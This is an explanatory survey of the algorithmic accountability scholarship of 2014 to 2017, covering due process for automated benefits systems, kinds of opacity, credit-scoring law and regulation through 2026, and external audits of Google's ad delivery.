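# Black-box algorithms and the algorithmic accountability scholarship of 2014 to 2017

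## What the scholarship was about and where it began

The aim of algorithmic accountability is to make those who run automated decision systems answer for the systems' decisions to the people affected, to courts, to regulators or to the public. The phrase came into wider use in the 2010s, as lenders, employers, courts, schools and welfare agencies handed more of their decisions about people to software. Much of that software was a black box, meaning that outsiders could see its inputs and outputs but not the steps between. Between 2014 and 2017, lawyers, computer scientists, sociologists and journalists wrote several works on the problem. Their legal starting point was Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article about American government agencies.

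Many of the later works concern scoring systems, which turn data about a person into a number or a rank that someone then uses to make a decision about that person. A lender compares a credit score with a cut-off, for instance, and a judge reads a risk score before passing sentence. The number is easy to read, but the formula behind it may not be, depending largely on whether a person wrote the formula or a computer derived it from data.

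### Written rules and learned rules

In a rules-based system, programmers turn each condition of a policy into an entry in a "decision table", and a separate part of the program, the rules engine, applies the table to the facts of a case. Citron gives the example of an American law that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which refer to others again. A programmer in a hurry may code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, but someone who can read both the code and the statute can find the mistake by comparing them.

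Machine learning works differently. The computer derives patterns from data, as *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains, and needs no set of predefined rules. Take a lender with records of 100,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the applicant (income, missed payments, years at the same address) and each w is the weight that fact carries. The programmer does not pick the weights. A training procedure starts from arbitrary ones, computes scores for the past borrowers, measures how far those scores miss the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error, many times over. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and the general form of the formula. But nobody decided what "years at the same address" should count for, and there is no statute to check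 that weight against. A person can read a formula with a dozen weights. Reading one with millions of them, combined in layers, explains very little.

### Due process, and whom it binds

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Property here includes benefits to which a statute entitles someone, such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In practice, due process requires notice and a hearing. The agency must tell the person what it intends to do and explain its evidence and reasoning, and it must give the person a fair chance to answer before a neutral decision-maker.

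How elaborate the hearing must be depends on the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court required a full evidentiary hearing, with cross-examination of witnesses, before officials could cut off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend that requirement to disability benefits. Eldridge had been receiving such benefits for a few years when the state agency that monitored his case sent him a questionnaire. The agency considered his answers, along with reports from his doctor and an independent medical consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ceased in May 1972. He disputed part of this by letter. The agency stood by its conclusion, and he sued, arguing that the government owed him a hearing before the money stopped. Two lower courts agreed with him. The Supreme Court reversed, six votes to two,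 and told judges to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedures will lead to a mistaken deprivation, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would take.

All of this went against Eldridge on the facts. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority thought that a worker who lost them by mistake would probably suffer less than a welfare recipient would. The agency's decision depended mostly on medical reports, which are easier to document than the facts in a typical welfare case. Eldridge could see the agency's evidence and reply in writing, and he could have a hearing afterwards, with back payment if he won.

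These duties fall on government. Private persons cannot violate someone's due process rights, as the law professor Sheldon Nahmod explained in a series for non-lawyers (Nahmod (2015), in *Know Your Constitution (8)*). Lawyers call this the state action doctrine, a name that the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces to the Fourteenth Amendment's words "No State shall". *State Action Doctrine* offers two reasons for it: legislatures can already control private conduct through ordinary statutes, and a constitution that bound everyone would give courts a great deal of power over private life. There are limited exceptions. California's courts, for example, require some powerful private bodies, such as hospitals and professional associations, to give members rudimentary notice and a hearing before expelling them. But a company that scores borrowers owes them no constitutional hearing,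 and any right to see or contest the score has to come from legislation or some other body of law. *The Scored Society* is of interest here because it proposed similar protections for people whom private firms score (Citron and Pasquale (2014)).

### Technological due process

Citron, then at the University of Maryland's law school, was writing about government, where the Constitution plainly applied. Her argument rests on an old distinction in American administrative law between deciding individual cases and making general rules. An agency that decides about one person on that person's particular facts owes that person notice and a hearing. It owes no individual hearings when it adopts a rule for a large number of people, but it must usually publish the proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. Citron argued that automated benefits systems had merged the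 two activities without keeping the safeguards of either. The software decided individual claims, while its programmers changed rules as they coded them and so made new policy without publication or public comment.

Her fullest example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare payments. State programmers filled in the decision tables, and a private contractor, EDS, built the rules engine. Colorado piloted the system for only twenty days in a few counties before using it statewide. By April 2007, programmers had embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in it. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. Newspapers reported the problem in 2005, and it was corrected in March 2007. Another rule denied Medicaid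 to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility".

The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. A state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases it sampled. These figures do not separate bad code from caseworkers' mistakes on an unfamiliar system. The count of wrong rules comes from the state's own notes on its corrections to the decision tables, so it is better evidence of bad code but leaves out any error that nobody had yet found.

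The people affected had little information about how the system reached its decisions. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Some notices gave no reason for ending benefits, and the system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Citron describes the case of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can raise her food stamp allotment, but the system does not. The caseworker may have entered the stay with her sister wrongly, or a programmer may have coded a rule that excluded anyone who stays with relatives. (The system also asked caseworkers whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for.) She would be entitled to a hearing if the cause was a factual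 mistake, and the public would be entitled to comment if it was a new rule, but without an audit trail she cannot find out which it was.

In Colorado, eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's recommendations. Citron attributed their failure to stop the errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. Part of her evidence came from aviation psychology, a field far removed from welfare administration, but the Colorado record is at least consistent with her explanation. She expected hearing officers to show the same bias. An expert who could analyse the code might counter it, but experts are expensive, and she thought the *Mathews* balancing test would produce the wrong result here.

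Her reasoning is partly arithmetic. A court that looks at a single case compares the cost of the expert with the loss that a correction would spare one claimant, and refuses the expert. But once programmers have corrected the code, applying the correction to other claimants costs almost nothing, so the court should count the losses spared to everyone the faulty code would affect, with future benefits discounted to their present value. If the expert costs $50,000 and the error costs each claimant $400, one claimant's loss can't justify the expense, but 5,000 claimants have $2 million at stake. Ordinary hearings are different because each new case incurs the cost again. The argument is good when the fault is in the code. If a caseworker has mistyped one person's income, however, the $50,000 buys a single correction, and nobody knows in advance which kind of fault the expert will find.

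To address these failures, Citron proposed that agencies build audit trails into every system. Hearing officers should be trained in automation bias and should explain in detail any reliance on a computer's finding. Vendors should publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the "No Fly" list. Agencies should test the software on made-up cases with known correct answers before launch and again whenever the policy changes. She also argued that people, rather than software, should apply policies that call for discretion.

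Citron also addressed an objection based on *Parratt v. Taylor*, a case in which prison guards had negligently lost a prisoner's mail-order goods. The Supreme Court held that a random mistake, which no state could foresee, calls only for compensation afterwards, and one could say the same of a programming error. Citron answered that programming errors happen all the time and officials can expect them, so the state can provide safeguards in advance.

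*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with the law professor Ryan Calo, gives much the same account in retrospect. It reports that wrong rules got into benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention than by design, and that missing audit trails made the results hard to challenge.

### Three kinds of opacity

Colorado's rules were written rules, but by 2016 more of the systems in dispute used machine learning. The word "algorithm" had also moved from programmers' jargon into everyday business talk, according to DataEthics' *How the machine 'thinks'*, a notice of a new article by Jenna Burrell. Burrell, a sociologist at Berkeley's School of Information, argued in the article that people were using "opacity" for three different problems, which call for different remedies.

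Opacity is intentional secrecy when a company or government agency conceals how its system works to protect a trade secret or avoid scrutiny. The obvious remedy is to require disclosure. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests laws that would push decision-makers towards open source software, but concedes that strong corporate and government interests stand in the way.

Opacity as technical illiteracy arises because reading and writing code is a specialist skill. Most people given the whole program would still not understand it. Better teaching of computing would help in the long run, and independent experts who advise the people affected would help sooner.

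The last kind of opacity comes from how machine learning works at scale. Burrell described a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason and interpret. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes this definition and renames it "cognitive mismatch". Even a specialist with full access may be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. Burrell's examples were a spam filter and a program that recognises handwritten digits. The remedy has to be technical. A designer can choose a simpler model that people can read, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, or add tools that generate explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds that such tools could also help with technical illiteracy, but treats secrecy as a separate problem that is hard to solve and that one would not always want to solve.

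One system can be opaque in more than one of these ways, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged. The Colorado software was proprietary, so disclosure was a sensible request. But a systems analyst told Citron that deciphering the code would have been slow and expensive even if the state had published it. A learned model may still be hard to understand even when it is published and an expert examines it. Burrell's central point, that the remedy should match the kind of opacity, is still in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts it to the governance of present-day AI, with six kinds of opacity instead of three.

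### The main works, 2014 to 2017

- January 2014: *The Scored Society*, by Citron and Pasquale, both law professors.
- 2015: *The Black Box Society*, a book by Frank Pasquale on secrecy in finance, search and reputation scoring.
- 2015: *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta, computer scientists.
- January 2016: *How the machine "thinks"*, by Jenna Burrell, sociologist.
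- May 2016: *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, journalists and data specialists.
- 2016: *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, by Bryce Goodman, a social scientist, and Seth Flaxman, a statistician.
- 2016: *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book for general readers by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance.
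- 2017: *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers who proposed cryptographic proofs that an agency had followed its own rules.
- 2017: *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, an article on the European Union's data protection law by Sandra Wachter, a lawyer, with Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, philosophers.

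## Credit scores and the proposal of due process for scored people

Citron's 2008 proposals dealt with government agencies. In 2014, she and Frank Pasquale, then her colleague at the University of Maryland, extended them to private firms in *The Scored Society*, using credit scoring as their case study. American law regulates credit scoring more closely than most other private scoring, but Citron and Pasquale found that it dealt with the accuracy of credit histories and barely regulated how those histories were turned into scores.

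Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect reports from lenders on who borrows and who pays on time. FICO, which began in 1956 as Fair, Isaac & Co., sells formulas that turn these reports into a number between 300 and 850, and the bureaus have also developed their own. Lenders use the number to predict default. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, announced that a loan would count as a "prime" investment only if the borrower scored at least 660. Borrowers with lower scores were "subprime". By the mid-2000s investors abroad were buying securities made up of American mortgages, and the score was much of what they knew about the borrowers.

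### Opacity, arbitrariness and disparate impact

Citron and Pasquale began with opacity, which makes the other faults hard to prove. Credit bureaus routinely refused to give details of their scoring formulas, and no outsider could audit those formulas. FICO publishes the rough weight of each category of information. Payment history counts for 35% of a score and the amounts owed for 30%. But borrowers cannot work out from these weights what to do. Someone who knows that the formula includes "credit utilisation", the share of a credit limit in use, still cannot tell whether using 25% of the limit is worse than using 15%. An ambitious borrower could try to reverse-engineer the formula, but this would be expensive and the results unreliable. In Burrell's terms, this opacity is mostly intentional secrecy, so disclosure could remove much of it.

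Citron and Pasquale's main evidence that credit scores are arbitrary is a study of 500,000 credit files, which they cite from a 2006 law review article by Carolyn Carter and colleagues. The study found that 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale reasoned that a substantial proportion of the assessments must be arbitrary unless the bureaus had different, undisclosed aims.

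That inference is too quick. A score depends on a formula f and a file D, and two bureaus may differ in both. The gap between their scores for one person splits into two parts:

f₁(D₁) − f₂(D₂) = [f₁(D₁) − f₁(D₂)] + [f₁(D₂) − f₂(D₂)]

The first bracket keeps the formula the same and changes the file, and the second does the reverse. Files can differ for ordinary reasons, such as a small lender reporting to only two bureaus or news of a payment reaching one bureau a week before another. Formulas can differ because one predicts default on any debt and another only on a mortgage. The 29% figure combines differences from all these causes.

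A footnote in the article helps separate the effect of the bureaus' files from the effect of their formulas. In 2006 the bureaus adopted a common formula, VantageScore, which should eliminate differences caused by the formulas. *BusinessWeek* reported that March that 70% of the spread remained. If so, most of the disagreement came from the files, although a magazine's figure from the month of the launch is weak evidence.

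A borrower may not care whether a gap between bureaus' scores comes from different formulas or different data. Someone with 640 at one bureau and 690 at another is subprime or prime depending on which score the lender uses (mortgage lenders commonly soften this by taking the middle of three scores). But the remedy depends on the cause, and publishing the formulas would not fix a gap caused by a lender that reports to only two bureaus. A wide gap also doesn't show that either score predicts badly. Testing that would require comparing scores with later defaults, and Citron and Pasquale offered no such comparison.

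Citron and Pasquale also described a homeowner who reported losing 40 points from a credit score for demanding proof that the company collecting the mortgage payments had a legal right to them. Campaigners had urged people to make this demand in 2010, amid revelations of foreclosure fraud, and a finance blog publicised the homeowner's report. Citron and Pasquale conceded that anyone could dismiss a single case as an outlier, but thought it typical and pointed to twenty years of complaints. The complaints are good evidence that people find the scores baffling, but much weaker evidence of how often the scores are wrong.

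The remaining charge is disparate impact, where a practice applies one rule to everyone but hurts one group more than another. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a score above 660, without looking at anyone's race, and 70% of white applicants but only 45% of Black applicants score that high. Citron and Pasquale gave the example of a formula that lowers people's scores for doing migratory work or low-paid service jobs. If most people in those jobs belong to racial minorities, the formula will lower minority applicants' chances even if no programmer intended harm.

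Much of their evidence came from insurance, where companies use credit data to set premiums. A 2003 report to the Ohio Civil Rights Commission concluded that such scoring "very likely" had a disparate impact on poor and minority people. The insurer Allstate paid a multimillion-dollar settlement over a scoring procedure that the plaintiffs said had harmed about five million Black and Hispanic customers. It also agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models, a kind of access that outsiders rarely get to a private score. However, the settlement did not establish whether the plaintiffs' claims were true, and these examples concern insurance scores, which are different from credit scores.

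The Federal Reserve Board reported to Congress in 2007 that Black and Hispanic borrowers had lower credit scores on average, but that the scores did predict repayment and the items in them were not simply proxies for race. Citron and Pasquale would reply that repayment records themselves reflect earlier discrimination. People who have faced discrimination have more trouble paying their bills, and their late payments enter the model as neutral facts. The resulting low score raises the price of their next loan, which makes default more likely. This is plausible, and it means that a score can be accurate and still unfair, so inspecting the formula alone cannot settle whether it is fair.

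### What the law made bureaus disclose

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to inspect their credit records, demand corrections and add a note if a dispute remains. In exchange, the industry won immunity from defamation suits. The Act at first covered only credit histories, but in 2003 Congress also required disclosure of the score, for a capped fee, along with up to four "key factors" that had lowered it.

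Citron and Pasquale saw little value in the key factors that credit bureaus must disclose. A phrase such as "type of bank accounts" explains almost nothing, and "too many revolving accounts" is listed even for people with high scores. If the score is a weighted sum of facts about a person, the law requires the bureau to disclose up to four of those facts but none of the weights. A borrower therefore cannot learn whether paying off a debt sixty days overdue will raise her score. The method for converting a credit history into a score remains a trade secret, with the same kind of protection as the recipe for Coca-Cola.

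Lenders also have duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The regulation bars scoring systems from using certain data, including race, sex, religion, national origin and whether the applicant has a telephone listing. A lender that turns someone down must give all the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it scored. This right is fairly strong as written, but Citron and Pasquale could find few cases that enforced it. They blamed the cost of suing, which usually exceeds what a single applicant stands to gain. Citron had found the same obstacle to hiring experts for benefits hearings.

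### Rights at each stage of scoring

Citron and Pasquale accepted that FICO and the bureaus are not state actors, and argued instead that the values behind due process should guide new oversight of them. Their plan divides scoring into four steps and attaches different rights to each:

1. **Gathering data.** Any firm with data on more than 2,000 people would come under the rules that already bind credit bureaus. People could see their data, correct it and learn who supplied it. Data brokers, firms that compile and sell personal information, were refusing to name their suppliers on grounds of confidentiality.
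2. **Calculating the score.** The calculation would ideally be public. Where a trade secret deserved protection, a closed review by experts would take the place of publication, but the firm would have to make the case for secrecy.
3. **Disseminating the score.** The firm would notify people whenever it passed on their score or data. Citron and Pasquale stopped there because the Supreme Court had recently held, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), that the First Amendment protects some sales of data. A ban on passing on scores might fail in court, whereas a notice adds speech and restricts none.
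4. **Using the score.** Systems used in critical settings such as employment, insurance and health care would need a licence and regular audits. Private bodies could issue the licences if a government agency had licensed those bodies first.

Citron and Pasquale called licensing scoring systems the most controversial of their proposals. Licensors would keep certain information out of scores. Brokers were selling lists of rape victims, people with AIDS and parents whose child had died in a car crash, and a licensor could ensure that being on such a list never affected a job application. It could hold public hearings on less obvious cases.

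The licensing scheme would need an act of Congress, which Citron and Pasquale did not expect soon. They therefore turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and could begin without new legislation. A practice is legally unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2008 the FTC had used this power against CompuCredit, a credit card company that used an undisclosed scoring model to cut customers' credit. The model penalised people for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. The case shows that the FTC could challenge one hidden score, but it did not give the agency the standing access to every scorer's code that the plan required.

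With that access, the FTC's technologists would examine the data, the source code and the programmers' notes on why they had chosen each variable. The computer scientist Edward Felten had suggested to Citron that the notes be included. The technologists would then run made-up cases through the system, some ordinary and some deliberately odd. They might submit two files that differ only in the applicant's occupation and see how much the scores differ. Citron and Pasquale wanted audits twice a year for most systems, and more often for firms with a bad record. The FTC would publish an assessment of each system's effects on protected groups, its arbitrary results and its harm to privacy.

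This kind of testing works for learned models as well as written formulas, because the examiner only has to submit cases and record the results. The audit trail that Citron had designed for benefits software is harder to apply to scoring systems. It would record the correlations and inferences behind a prediction so that a person could challenge the mistaken ones, if necessary through a neutral expert bound to secrecy. But a score can depend on hundreds of changing variables, and even a complete and accurate record of how they combined may contain nothing the applicant can dispute.

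### The bill thirty days overdue

Their most practical idea is interactive modelling, a tool that lets people change entries in their own credit history and see how their score changes. They imagined a woman with a bill thirty days overdue. She can take out a payday loan at a very high interest rate and settle the bill now, or work overtime and pay it herself in forty days. By then it will be seventy days late, past the sixty-day mark at which her score may fall again. She has no way of knowing how far it would fall. The payday loan may be worth taking if she would lose 100 points, but she should probably work the overtime if she would lose only five.

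The tool would compute the score on her real file and on an altered one, and show the difference. It would work without showing her the formula, whether a person or a computer had written it. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that later writers proposed for European law. Canada's immigration service already offered a similar online test, where would-be immigrants could see how many points they would gain by learning French or taking a graduate degree.

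Bureaus could object that no one can promise how much a late payment will lower a score next month, because scores change with the economy and a default counts for less in a year of mass foreclosures than in a good year. Citron and Pasquale answered that bureaus could make the hypothetical change to a consumer's file, run it through old versions of the software, and show how the score would have changed on, say, three past dates.

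"The Scored Society" also does not work through the tension between trade secrecy and its proposed tool for testing how hypothetical changes would affect a person's score. If a score is a plain weighted sum of twenty facts, a rival who changes one fact at a time can recover every weight from twenty-one trials. Real scoring formulas are more complicated and would take more trials, but unlimited use of the tool would gradually reveal them. A bureau could cap the number of trials, since someone with one overdue bill would need only a handful.

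### The gaming objection and Tal Zarsky

The industry's standard defence of secrecy is that people would game an open formula. Citron and Pasquale conceded part of this. If everyone learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, people desperate for a loan would be the most likely to arrange to have four, and the number would no longer be informative to lenders. But they denied that the danger was general. A website owner can cheaply cheat a search engine by setting up hundreds of worthless pages that link to his own, whereas the signals in a credit file cost far more to fake.

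This answer is stronger for some signals than for others. Years of on-time payments are hard to fake, and a borrower who "games" the score by paying her bills has become a better risk, which is what the lender wanted. Opening a fourth account, by contrast, is easy. The answer is therefore a stronger argument for publishing how a formula treats late payments than for publishing the whole formula. Citron and Pasquale also argued that gaming is no reason to keep the formula from the FTC or from experts under a duty of confidence.

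Citron and Pasquale also cited a critic, Odysseas Papadimitriou, who predicted on a consumer finance blog in 2012 that if the standard formulas became public and less useful, more lenders would build private scores that consumers could never see. Citron and Pasquale's proposal to license the use of scores would cover some of those private systems, unlike a rule that only made the bureaus' formulas public.

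Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, had already treated transparency as a matter of degree in *Transparent Predictions* (2013). He argued that telling the public what kinds of data go into a prediction posed little risk to society, unless the data came from secret government data sets. Citron and Pasquale adopted this argument and went further. They acknowledged legitimate arguments for keeping some code and models secret, but held that secret automated scoring threatened human dignity enough to outweigh them. At the very least, they wrote, people who are denied credit, work or housing because of a score need notice and a chance to challenge it.

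Zarsky responded later in 2014 with *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, arguing that the charge of discrimination covers several different wrongs, which call for separate treatment. The distinction matters for the remedies because an examiner who looks for a deliberate stand-in for race will search the code and the programmers' notes, while one who looks for unequal results needs to know the race of the people scored and can ignore the code. Somebody must also decide whether it is wrong to give lower scores to groups that no statute protects, such as people who have paid for therapy. The closest thing to a reply is in Citron and Pasquale's original article, which leaves such questions to licensing bodies and public hearings but gives them no standard to apply.

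### *The Black Box Society*

Pasquale's 2015 book made credit scoring part of a larger argument about reputation, search and finance. He used "black box" in two senses: the recorder that stores everything that happens on a flight, and a device whose workings nobody can see. Large firms, he argued, increasingly record people's lives while their own workings remain hidden, as if behind a one-way mirror.

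On reputation, he described how data brokers, employers and insurers draw conclusions about people from their purchases and browsing, often without their knowledge. On search, he argued that a company such as Google can decide whether a business succeeds or fails by changing its place in the results, and that a business moved down the list cannot tell whether the company judged its quality fairly or was attacking a competitor. On finance, he argued that banks and rating agencies used complicated models and products to hide risks from investors and regulators before the crash of 2008. Credit scores connect reputation with finance. *The Scored Society* had already argued that they gave subprime mortgages a false precision and replaced the varied judgements of local loan officers with one method that failed everywhere at once.

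Pasquale distinguished three ways of withholding information. Real secrecy puts a barrier in front of it, such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know something to keep it private, as under trade secret law and confidentiality agreements. Obfuscation is an attempt to conceal information after secrecy has failed, for instance by answering an investigator's request with thirty million pages of documents. Disclosure is therefore not enough on its own. His main remedy was "qualified transparency", in which regulators, courts or other trusted reviewers see information that the general public does not.

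All three assume that someone wants to hide something. David Auerbach, a writer and former Google software engineer, took up this assumption in *The Code We Can't Control*, a review for *Slate* in January 2015. He thought Pasquale credited the companies with more control over their systems than they have, since even insiders cannot fully foresee what their algorithms will do. A year later, Burrell included this difficulty in her third kind of opacity, which can exist without anyone keeping a secret. The difficulty is a serious objection to treating disclosure as the cure, but a weaker one to holding the firm responsible, because a company that cannot explain its model can still measure whom the model turns down.

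### Credit scoring law in 2026

Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and this now includes lenders that use machine-learned models. With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by arithmetic. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

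Suppose an applicant earns 40 points for her payment record and 10 for the length of her credit history. If people who just passed averaged 70 and 30, she fell short by 30 and 20, so her payment record is the main reason for the denial. If all applicants averaged 60 and 35, she fell short by 20 and 25, so the main reason is her short history. Either answer complies with the rules for explaining a credit denial. In a machine-learning model, the effect of a missed payment may depend on income, the age of the account and many other inputs, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender needs another method to divide the score among the inputs, and different methods divide it differently.

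The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, addressed the problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary for clients, the CFPB's position was that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In a second circular, released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register as CFPB (2024), the agency told lenders that use AI that they may not tick a reason on its sample form when none of the listed reasons fits.

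The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, as one of 67 withdrawals (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). "Multiple" withdrawn items dealt with AI and credit denials, according to the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. The circulars only interpreted the regulation, which did not change. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give accurate reasons for denying credit, although the agency no longer has a published warning to that effect. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has explained to lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC (2025)).

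Disparate-impact protections have fared worse. Since 1977 Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. Under such a test, a lender whose neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group must show a legitimate business need for it, and can still lose if a less harmful rule would serve that need as well. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement (NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that removed the effects test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*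 (2026)).

Even before that, the agency had told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Such evidence will be scarce where a training procedure sets the weights, unless someone chose the inputs as stand-ins for race. Citron and Pasquale wanted the FTC to test scores for bias, but in August 2026 the FTC ended its own disparate-impact enforcement under antidiscrimination law (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

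On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The centre's Odette Williamson argued that credit discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in financial products that use AI. The suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

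States can be stricter than the federal Act, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that they can avoid liability for unequal results only by considering race when making loans, which federal law forbids. Supporters of the effects test can answer that a lender may instead look for another neutral formula that predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap in results. Checking whether a given model has such an alternative requires the kind of access to data and code that Citron and Pasquale asked for in 2014.

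## Online advertising and audits from outside

Researchers who studied online advertising lacked the access that Citron and Pasquale wanted for regulators, so they relied on algorithm audits. They gave a system inputs they chose, recorded the outputs and compared the results between groups. Two early audits examined Google's advertising network, which placed ads for millions of advertisers on millions of websites.

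### Arrest ads beside people's names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a Google search for her name brought up an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, which sold public records, had no arrest record under her name. It did have arrest records for three women named Jill, but the ads beside their names did not mention arrest.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names that parents give mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She then searched the web for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. Where she found a photograph, it showed a Black person for 88% of the Black-identifying names and a white person for 96% of the white-identifying ones. In September and October 2012 she searched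 for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's cookies between searches so that one would not affect the next.

| Site | First names | Names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 835 | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 1,349 | 638 | 308 | 48% |
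| Google | Black-identifying | 835 | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google | White-identifying | 1,349 | 66 | 53 | 80% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on Reuters less than 0.1% of the time, and a gap as large as the one on Google less than 1% of the time. Sweeney also applied a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which regulators suspect discrimination if one group's rate of good outcomes is below 80% of another's. On Reuters, 40% of the ads for Black-identifying names were neutral, against 52% for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77%. That would have counted as evidence of discrimination if the ads had been hiring decisions.

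These shares leave out everyone whose name brought up no Instant Checkmate ad. Per 100 names searched, Google displayed about 40 arrest ads for the Black-identifying names and about four for the white-identifying ones. This gap is much wider but harder to interpret, because Sweeney had deliberately collected extra white-identifying names, the people with those names tended to be more prominent online, and Instant Checkmate may have bid on different names.

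Sweeney left open why arrest ads appeared more often for Black-identifying names. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad for the same search. Google's software displayed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever version drew the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied arrest wording more often for Black-identifying names, or it might have supplied the same versions for everyone and the public clicked on the arrest version more often when the name sounded Black. The company's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned ad text by last name, not first name. If so, the public's clicks are the likelier cause, but she could not check this from outside. She thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible despite legal threats.

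### AdFisher's simulated users

Sweeney could choose which names to search for, but two real names always differ in more than race. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014; shorter journal version 2015) avoided this problem in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* by simulating the people. Their program, AdFisher, opened fresh copies of Firefox and made each one act as a separate user. On Google's Ad Settings page, people could see and edit the gender and interests the company had on file for them, so AdFisher could change a simulated user's gender and keep everything else the same.

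The test for a difference between the groups is easiest to follow with a single batch of ten browsers:

1. AdFisher randomly picks five browsers and sets their gender to female. It sets the other five to male.
2. All ten visit the same 100 employment websites, then collect the ads that Google places on the *Times of India* site.
3. AdFisher computes a number that measures how much the two groups' ads differ.
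4. It ignores the real labels, divides the ten browsers into two groups of five in every possible way, and computes the same number each time. There are 252 ways.
5. The p-value is the share of those divisions that give a number at least as large as the real one.

If the gender setting has no effect, the real division of the browsers is just one of 252 equally likely divisions. If it alone gives the largest number, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%. This method, called a permutation test, suits advertising because it does not assume that each browser's ads are independent of the others'. That assumption would probably be false, because browsers compete for ads from the same advertisers' budgets.

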